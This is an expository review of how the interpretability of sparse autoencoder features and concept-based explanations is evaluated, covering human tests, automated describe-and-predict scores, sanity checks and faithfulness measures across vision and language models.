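*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that averaging over features then gives a score for the whole SAE. It also describes a later system from the research group EleutherAI that is about 150 times cheaper, partly because its language model only has to predict whether a passage activates the feature, not a number for each token.

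This test has an advantage over measures of likeness because a description must hold for new examples. But a low score doesn't always mean that the feature is incoherent. The feature may be coherent but hard to describe briefly, the description may be bad, or the second model may have misapplied a good description. For these reasons, Paulo and Belrose developed a test that doesn't use descriptions.

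A high score can also mislead. For Ferrando and colleagues' branches feature, the incorrect description "bird perched on a branch" would predict the activations well if the new examples were birds on branches and random pictures of kitchens. Only images of birds without branches, or branches without birds, would expose the mistake. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate such scores, and proposes checks to remove or separate them.

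### A version for images

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had the model LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square. The language model Gemma then read the description and activation for each square in five images that strongly activate a feature, and inferred what the feature responds to. Finally, it predicted the activations in five more such images and five random ones from their descriptions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all 160 squares.

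Shuffling the descriptions among the squares, as a control, lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so Gemma's predictions depended on the content of the descriptions. The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. With one SAE, it ranged from 0.20 for the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 for a version with six times as many parameters.

They then gave people the same task for two features, branches and water. Participants saw five photographs of birds with each square's activation marked as low, medium or high, described the feature in their own words, and filled in the squares of ten new photographs. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable descriptions. Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

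Of the 20 test photographs for the two features, six were unusable because the feature was inactive everywhere in them, which makes a correlation impossible to compute. For the other 14, Gemma's score and people's average score had a correlation of 0.62. With so few photographs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

Chiaburu and colleagues take this correlation as support for their score, but it shows only that Gemma and people tended to find the same photographs difficult. To replace human judges, the score would have to separate clear features from obscure ones. The survey could not test this because both of its features were clear. A study would need dozens of features of varying quality, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

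### Why do the scores disagree?

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with established measures across 27 set-ups, combining three types of SAE, three image networks and three datasets. The measures included the Monosemanticity Score, reconstruction accuracy, the share of active units, and several properties of the SAE's directions. One of these properties, called "coherence", is the highest similarity between any two directions, so a high value suggests duplicates. It is unrelated to the 2019 criterion.

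Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and all three concerned the share of active units and the geometry of the directions. Neither the new score nor the Monosemanticity Score correlated strongly with any other measure. The set-up with the highest average on the new score (0.43) had the second-lowest Monosemanticity Score of the 27.

Part of the disagreement may come from a difference in formulas. The published Monosemanticity Score divides by the sum of the weights, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of pairs of images, as does an earlier version of the original paper. In the example with the koalas and the ruler, suppose the dataset has 100 images, which form 4,950 pairs. The published formula still gives 0.81 / 1.70 ≈ 0.48. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.81 / 4,950 ≈ 0.0002, because nearly all the pairs have a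 weight of zero. Under this second formula, a feature that is rarely active gets a low score even if all its examples are koalas.

The results fit this explanation. The table shows the average result across the nine set-ups for each type of SAE. The standard type penalises total activity, the top-K type keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, and the matching-pursuit type picks one unit at a time.

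| Type of SAE | Share of units active | Monosemanticity Score, divided by number of pairs | Describe-and-predict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The Monosemanticity Score falls as the share of active units falls. Its values are also all far below the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 that Chiaburu and colleagues quote from the original work, although they attribute the difference to training on parts of images instead of whole ones. Recomputing the scores with the published formula would show how much of the disagreement remains.

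The two scores would probably still disagree on some features, because they measure different things. The Monosemanticity Score compares whole images, while the describe-and-predict score concerns single squares within them. A feature for branches might be active in photographs of a robin in snow, an owl at night and a parrot in a forest. The photographs don't look much alike overall, but a language model told that the feature is about branches can easily predict where it will be active.

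The describe-and-predict score has its own sources of error. The written descriptions lose visual information, and Gemma's explanations often used generic words. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score might result from a weakness at any step of the process rather than from an obscure feature.

The comparison also uses averages over whole SAEs. Two measures could agree on which features are clear within each SAE and still rank the SAEs differently, for instance if one also depends on how often features are active. A correlation of 0.5 counts as disagreement under the 0.6 standard, although it would be unlikely to arise by chance among 27 independent set-ups.

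A researcher using the Monosemanticity Score, as computed here, would choose a standard SAE, while one using the describe-and-predict score would choose a matching-pursuit SAE. Chiaburu and colleagues' survey can't settle the choice, because both of its features came from a matching-pursuit SAE. Settling it would require showing people features from both types of SAE.

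## Are the features of more capable vision models easier to understand?

Researchers have also compared whole vision models by how well people understand their features. More capable models might have features that are easier to understand, for two reasons. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to represent several things with the same units. Models trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same properties of an image. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023, using a task that several of them had helped develop in 2020.

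### Which of two photographs?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a forced-choice test to study whether people can predict how a unit inside a classifier will respond to a new photograph. They used InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues had examined by hand.

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
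2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they expect to activate the unit strongly.
4. The unit's score is the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Ten participants were right 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82 percent of the time when a program had generated the images to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than lay people.

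There were early signs that people might not need to understand the unit to find the correct image. Participants did better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and three said that the weak ones had played an important part in their decisions. Borowski and colleagues also wrote that they were often surprised, and unable to explain it, when participants found the correct image.

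### Nine models and no gain from scale

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, compares nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers took the test. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit.

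With photographs as reference images, every model scored around 80 percent, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (a network that divides an image into square patches and relates them to each other), scored lower than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent and was unrelated to these scores. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so the study could have missed smaller ones.

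A score of 80 percent also overstates how well people understood the units. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. With generated reference images, scores fell almost to chance. The units people found easiest in the original test were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder version.

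### Finding the answer by elimination

Participants can pass the forced-choice test without any idea of what the unit responds to, a flaw that matters when researchers use the test to compare models. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can reject that photograph and choose the other.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 comparison of vision models by Colin and colleagues, measured this shortcut by replacing the strongly activating reference images. The replacements came from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, and reveal little or nothing about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, people should have scored 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 percent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants). Both scores are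 significantly above chance, and the shortcut evidently helps more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

The table compares these baselines with the scores from the 2023 study.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement over the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

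ResNet-50 has the higher original score, but ViT-B/32 leads once the baseline is subtracted, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the method used to correct for the shortcut. ViT-B/32 has a lower baseline and therefore more room to improve. The last row adjusts for this using the formula that corrects odd-one-out scores for guessing, with the measured baseline in place of chance. After this correction, the two models are practically tied.

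Each baseline also has a margin of error of about two points, so the control is good evidence that ResNet-50's three-point lead means little, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32's units are clearer. It covered only two of the nine models, so we don't know how the others would rank after a correction. The shortcut could have hidden real differences between models, because the two baselines differ by more than six points and the nine original scores lie close together. The automated score from 2024 is based on the same test and may have the same problem.

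Testing single units can also hide differences between networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 481 people on ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG16. People recognised a common visual pattern more reliably in features found by methods such as SAEs and NMF than in single units. ResNet-50 was clearer than VGG16 only when people judged those features, probably because it mixes more things within each unit.

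### Click on it, then describe it

For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that offer no wrong image to eliminate. They also tested SAE features instead of single units. To compare features with similar roles in different models, they trained a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each model and used the same 559 images for every model, one from each broad class. For each image, they took the three SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per model and almost 6,000 different features in all. They collected only a few judgements for most features, because a pilot had shown that a model's average stabilises faster with more features than with more judgements per feature.

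In both tasks, the participant sees an image generated to activate the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap of where the feature is active in each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

In the clicking task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. A program looks up the value of the new photograph's heatmap at that place and computes *p*, the share of pixels with a value no higher than this. It does the same for the heatmap's mean value, which gives *m*. The score *s* is

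s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 60 percent of the pixels lie at or below the mean, so *m* = 0.6. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.875. A click at the 30th percentile scores 0.25, and a click on a spot with the mean value scores 0.5.

Someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, or 0.45 in this example, because every percentile would be equally likely. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. A real person who has no idea what the feature is will probably click on the main object rather than at random, and this may often be right. Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative images for the clicking task, so we don't know how high such a person would score, or whether the score would differ between models as it did in the forced-choice test.

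In the other task, participants describe the feature in a short text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions for fit and agreement. For fit, they cut a small square around the most active point of each of the nine photographs and use CLIP to compute the average similarity between the description and the squares. Descriptions paired with images of a different feature average 0.19, and actual scores range from 0.13 to 0.35. For agreement, they use a language model to compute how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

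### Six vision transformers

The study compared two supervised models, trained on labelled images, with four foundation models, trained on large image collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All four have the same basic design and size as the larger supervised model, ViT-B. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

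The table shows each model's median click and description scores. The last two rows come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same click data.

| | ViT-S (supervised, small) | ViT-B (supervised) | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score, out of 100 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
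| Fit of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 78.9% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Match with people's broad categories | 47.5% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 43.3% | 50.7% | 40.8% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicking, fit and agreement. The differences in fit are small in absolute terms but larger relative to the baseline of 0.19, which ViT-B's descriptions exceeded by 0.083 and SigLIP's by 0.063. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, also scored above all four, though its lead over CLIP and DINOv3 on clicking was less than a point.

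People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 ranked last on clicking and agreement and second to last on fit. Average confidence differed by at most 0.3 points between models, so people hardly noticed which models' features they understood badly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when people judged PCA's concepts.

ViT-B is the only supervised model in the comparison, so the results can't show whether supervised training in general produces clearer features. The choice of images may also have favoured ViT-B, because the SAEs, the added classifiers and the tests all used ImageNet photographs. A model trained to predict labels may have features that closely match ImageNet's categories, which people can easily name. A foundation model may have clear features for things that seldom matter when sorting ImageNet photographs, and the study would have missed them.

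### Does capability come at a cost?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's scores and how well the models classify images, divide scenes into labelled regions, or tell which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, and that the foundation models' lower scores do not result from their greater capability.

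Six models are too few to support this conclusion. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy is −0.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate benefit. For classification and scene division, all six correlations with people's scores are negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. Only the third benchmark gives correlations near zero. The results are evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically have clearer features, but they don't rule out a trade-off.

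### Focused activations and broad categories

Two properties of the models did correlate with people's scores. One is how focused a feature's activity is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured this by applying the Hoyer index to the heatmaps:

H = (√n − sum of the values / √(sum of their squares)) / (√n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels. For a heatmap of four pixels, the index is 0 if all have the same value and 1 if only one is active. If two are equally active and the others are zero, it is 2 − 2/√2 ≈ 0.59. Across the six models, the average index had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. It is easier for people to tell what matters to a feature when it is active only on a beak than when it is active over half the picture.

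The correlation with click scores may partly be an artifact, because RISE heatmaps are used both to measure focus and to define the correct clicks. They also determine which squares the program uses to score fit. Agreement between descriptions avoids this problem, but participants saw the heatmaps before writing their descriptions, so a focused heatmap may have illustrated the feature more clearly, whether or not the feature is a clearer concept. In the 2023 data, where people saw no heatmaps, units with a sharp peak of activity were no easier to understand than others.

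The other property is how well a model's similarities match people's when they compare very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass. This match, measured with the three-object odd-one-out task that Muttenthaler and colleagues also used, correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85. The match on finer similarities, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not correlate significantly with the scores.

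These figures are fragile. Colin and colleagues describe the 0.84 for click scores as a rank correlation, but their published values give a Pearson correlation of 0.84 and a rank correlation of 0.77. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 0.77 would drop to 0.60 if CLIP and DINOv3, whose click scores differ by 0.1 points, swapped places. A second dataset of broad comparisons gave nonsignificant correlations of 0.6 to 0.71. The researchers also acknowledge that focus and agreement with broad categories may vary together across these models, in which case they can't tell which one matters.

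### Would another measure give the same ranking?

RISE heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active, so a correct click can count as wrong. To check how much this matters, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The ranking is therefore more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle, and the size of ViT-B's lead depends heavily on the heatmap method.

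The features also depend on the SAE's random start. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different start, about 84 percent of DINOv2's features had a close match in the second SAE, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Counting only matched features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead, so unstable features don't explain the main result.

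All the features came from the end of the network, which may have favoured CLIP. In the 2023 study, people understood later layers clearly better than earlier ones in the two CLIP models, but a layer's position made little difference in most models. The study also included no foundation model larger than ViT-B, so it can't show whether features become easier to understand as such models grow.

Automated scores don't settle the ranking either. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 set-ups, nine each for DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The standard transformer had the highest Monosemanticity Score for every combination of SAE type and dataset, which seems to agree with the human results. But the researchers measured similarity with a different network for each model, which can change the score greatly. On their describe-and-predict score, which used the same procedure for every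 model, the standard transformer came last for six of the nine combinations. The DINOv2 model they used was also smaller than the other two models.

### Changing one model

Changing a model and testing it again gives better evidence about causes than comparing six models that differ in many ways. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the clicking task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human judgements of similarity. People made these judgements by comparing closely related images, so the judgements concern fine similarities rather than broad categories.

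Among 119 participants, the median click score was 71.2 for the original model and 86.8 for the retrained version, which is about the same as ViT-B's score in the larger study. This seems to contradict that study's finding that agreement on fine similarities doesn't matter. However, its six models all matched people's judgments on 83.5 to 87.8 percent of the fine comparisons, too narrow a range to reveal much, while the retrained model reached 95.5 percent.

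The features of the DINOv2 retrained on human judgements were also visibly more focused, which fits the correlation across the six models, though the experiment doesn't show that focus caused the improvement. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages focused features, scored 78.1, which is not significantly different from the original DINOv2. The experiment didn't include a DINOv2 retrained on anything else, so any further training that narrows the features might have had a similar effect.

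The retrained model's features were clearer, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84 to 77 percent, possibly because it now made less use of the wider scene.

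## What can a clear concept fail to show about the model?

People understood the retrained DINOv2's features better than the original's, but someone can understand a feature's examples and still be wrong about the model. Tests of understanding show people a few images or passages and measure whether they see a pattern. That pattern may come from the collection of examples or from the method that found the feature, and the model may make the same predictions without the pattern.

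### SAEs that could barely learn

One way to find out how much an interpretability score owes to training is to restrict what an SAE can learn and score it again. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Each SAE unit has encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training normally adjusts both from random starting values. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

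- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random. The SAE learns only the directions and how strongly an input must match before a unit becomes active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The researchers scored interpretability with a describe-and-predict test on 200 units, in which GPT-4o-mini judged which of 100 passages activate each unit. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one about 0.87.

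The soft-frozen SAE is far from random, so this doesn't mean that random features are as clear as trained ones. Its encoder trains freely, and the encoder determines which passages activate a unit. Its directions can also change more than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. A unit can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of a learned one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to one of the model's true features can then reach about 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

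The frozen encoder is a stricter test because chance largely determines what each unit responds to. About 30 percent of its units scored above 0.7, so some random units look clear, but far fewer than in a trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well a single unit identifies a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. The best units scored 0.69 with a frozen decoder and 0.72 after full training, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They note that among tens of thousands of units, some will fit almost any property by chance. In another test, they changed units to alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. Across all restricted versions, layers and models, however, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons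 on these two tests, even with only three training runs per version. The researchers describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs, which is too strong for many of these results.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 units, about 20 of which could be active at a time. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

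Almost all the directions that the SAEs found were among the most frequent. Some directions occurred in one example in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. I calculate from these settings that the most frequent 8 percent account for about 55 percent of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those misses most of the directions but less than half of the activity. But rarity doesn't explain every failure. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9 percent of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200.

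Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results show that good scores for an SAE's units don't establish that it has found the model's own features. They don't show that trained features are meaningless, and the evidence for a new SAE would be better if it clearly outscored its frozen versions. The evidence for images is more limited. The researchers compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by eye, and found that some trained features were clearer but many were ambiguous.

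### One neuron, three meanings

Random directions can look meaningful because of how a model arranges its inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe coming across this effect in an early Google language model, which they used to turn each sentence into 768 activations. They searched three datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

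To find out how common such patterns are, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern therefore doesn't show that a neuron is special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

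BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. Similarly, the easternmost villages of mainland France are in Alsace, and many have German-sounding names, while the easternmost villages of Italy are near Otranto, among olive groves. These patterns are real, but "east" doesn't mean having a German-sounding name or being among olive groves.

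Some directions do keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This happened for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 percent in one of the Wikipedia collections. For about 6 percent of pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily in the same direction in both collections, roughly twice the share expected if the two collections were unrelated.

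The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They studied neurons and random directions in one model. SAE features may be more stable, but top examples from a single dataset can't show whether they are. Similarly, a unit's name may depend on which labelled dataset was used to name it.

### New text that should activate the feature

A feature's examples show which inputs activate it, but not which similar inputs don't. Suppose all the top examples of a feature are harmful requests. An engineer might use the feature to detect harmful requests, even if it doesn't activate on most of them.

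*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for such gaps. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini isn't given a description of the feature, because a vague one could lead it to write passages that don't match the feature.

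The test was applied to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. An automated test had rated 1,347 of the features examined as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 (about 6 percent) responded to no more than half of the new passages that seemed to fit them, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini's imitations were at fault, annotators judged 62 imitations that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real examples and passages written for other features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79 percent of the failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples. The imitations were therefore convincing to people, even though they didn't activate the features.

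One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Because training rewards an SAE for using few units, a specific feature may replace a general one. A feature for mathematics might then be inactive on texts about algebra because algebra has its own feature. Wider SAEs have room for more specific features, and their average sensitivity was indeed lower, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000.

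The 6 percent figure applies to only some of the SAE's features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and excluded 79 percent of them, either because a feature was too rare or because it often failed to respond to its own examples once a program had shortened them. Features that depend on a longer context could be more or less sensitive than the ones that remained.

### Does the prediction depend on the concept?

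A feature can respond to everything that fits its description and still make no difference to the prediction, so the 2019 list includes importance as a separate criterion. Ghorbani and colleagues tested importance on 1,000 photographs that ACE had not used to find its concepts. A program cut each photograph into pieces and assigned each piece to the concept with the most similar examples. It then added or removed the concepts one at a time, starting with the one with the highest TCAV score.

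With the five most important concepts present, the classifier reached about 80 percent of its original accuracy. Without them, it misclassified more than 80 percent of the photographs it had originally classified correctly.

In another experiment, the researchers scattered pieces of a category's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. The classifier recognized "zebra" from pieces of striped skin, although the image contained no animal. It classified more than 80 percent of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 categories, and more than 40 percent for over half of the categories. Guessing among a thousand categories would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

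The collages show that a few concepts can be sufficient for a prediction. Under the 2019 criterion, a concept must be necessary. Only the removals test this, and it is hard to remove a concept without changing the image in other ways. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that ACE's test covers the removed pieces with grey, and that a network can behave unpredictably on images unlike those it was trained on. The classifier may be reacting to the grey holes as well as to the missing concept. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order for comparison, but this controls for the holes only if the important concepts don't cover more of the picture than the others.

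In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a classifier that sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft. Sharma chose eight SAE features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. Blurring one of these patches and its surroundings changed the prediction 22 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for a random region of the same image. Setting the feature to zero inside the network, across the whole image, never changed the prediction.

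One of these features responded mainly to rear landing gear, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. The classifier gave the same answers without this feature, though a viewer could easily conclude from the patches that the classifier uses it to recognise a 737. Other features probably carry similar evidence. Blurring the region removes all of that evidence at once, along with anything else there. Sharma suggests that switching off groups of related features might have a larger effect. The study covers only eight hand-picked features from one SAE, so it can't show how often a classifier can do without a clear feature.

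### The most faithful concepts were the hardest to understand

An explanation usually lists several concepts, which may each be important but together still leave out much of what the model computes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much ICE's concepts leave out. They rebuilt a classifier's activations from 5 to 50 concepts per category, passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and compared the output with the original output.

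PCA's concepts were the most faithful. NMF's were nearly as faithful but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering's were the least faithful. In the matching task, people had done much worse with PCA's concepts than with NMF's, so the most faithful concepts were also the hardest to understand. But more faithful concepts aren't always harder to understand, since NMF's were more faithful than clustering's and people understood them at least as well.

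*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose how to handle the conflict. The method explains a scene classifier through 16 or 32 weighted concepts, such as "bed" or "road". The user decides whether the explanation should reproduce the classifier's scores for all categories or only its top answer, and whether the concepts are yes-or-no values, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. The researchers consider yes-or-no values the most understandable, since it is easier to reason about whether a bed is present than about a 0.74 probability that it is.

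When explanations had to reproduce all the scores, yes-or-no concepts, the clearest form, were less faithful than unrestricted numbers, the least clear. With a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's was 4.20 for yes-or-no concepts and 0.93 for unrestricted numbers. With a classifier of specific scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens, the distances were 4.12 and 2.20. A less clear form wasn't always more faithful, since probabilities did worse than yes-or-no concepts on indoor and outdoor scenes, with a distance of 6.79.

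Part of this loss arises because the yes-or-no values are labels that people gave the photographs, whereas the other two forms come from the network's activations. The clearest explanations therefore describe which labels go with which outputs and use nothing from inside the network.

No person judged how understandable these explanations were, and some are baffling. One explanation of "bedroom" with yes-or-no concepts gave the largest weights to "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Another gave them to "bed", "building" and "pillow", with "building" counting against a bedroom. Both have the same simple form, but only the second makes sense to a reader. Explanations of the same scene under different settings typically shared just one of their ten most important concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that simplifying the form of a concept can make an explanation less faithful, but they don't show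 that it makes the explanation easier to understand.

### Can a reader work out the prediction?

Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. ICE's measure uses the rebuilt activations but not the concepts' importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on an explanation that combined the classifier's own directions with random importance scores. The explanation received a perfect faithfulness score, although its importance scores would have badly misled a reader who relied on them.

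Their alternative, SURF, uses only the concepts and their importance scores. For each category, it multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by the concept's importance and adds up the results:

predicted score = Σ (importance × amount)

It then compares these predicted scores with the classifier's scores for every category. One version converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier gives "police van" 0.7, "ambulance" 0.2 and "taxi" 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the error is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The error ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible.

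The table shows results for a classifier of everyday objects and animals, with five concepts per category. It covers six of the seven methods tested. The last row is a deliberately random explanation.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top category as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
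| Concept-Shap | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| Random directions and importance | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE's error is about as large as in the police van example. Most of the explanations nearly always lead to the right category but give the wrong probabilities. They might help explain why the classifier chose "police van", but would be a poor guide to how close it came to choosing "ambulance".

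SURF puts methods that were not designed for this use at a disadvantage. CRAFT and ICE derive a category's concepts only from images of that category, while SURF applies those concepts to every image. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance, not weights to multiply and add, which may explain some of its error. CRAFT also did well in a test where people predicted the labels of huskies and wolves, so an explanation can teach people something useful about a classifier without reproducing its scores. SURF applies only to a network's final layer, so the results don't show how faithful concepts from earlier layers are.

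The method with clearer concepts is sometimes also the more faithful one. People recognised more of HU-MCD's concepts than of MCD's, and with five concepts HU-MCD was also slightly more faithful. MCD was more faithful when both methods could use more concepts.

### Predictions made from concepts

FaCT builds the concepts into the model, so it doesn't need to approximate a finished one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) between two layers of an image classifier. The later layers receive only what the SAE reconstructs, so all the information that reaches the prediction passes through the concepts.

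The classifier is a B-cos network, in which each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input and adds no constants. For any one photograph, the whole calculation from the concepts to a category's score therefore reduces to a weighted sum:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

Here each *u* is a concept's activation and each *w* is its weight for this photograph. Each product of *u* and *w* is that concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 percent of the "school bus" score.

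Because all categories share the same concepts, the concepts' contributions can also help explain a mistake. When FaCT classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports. A saliency map of the same photograph did not clearly show the reason for the mistake.

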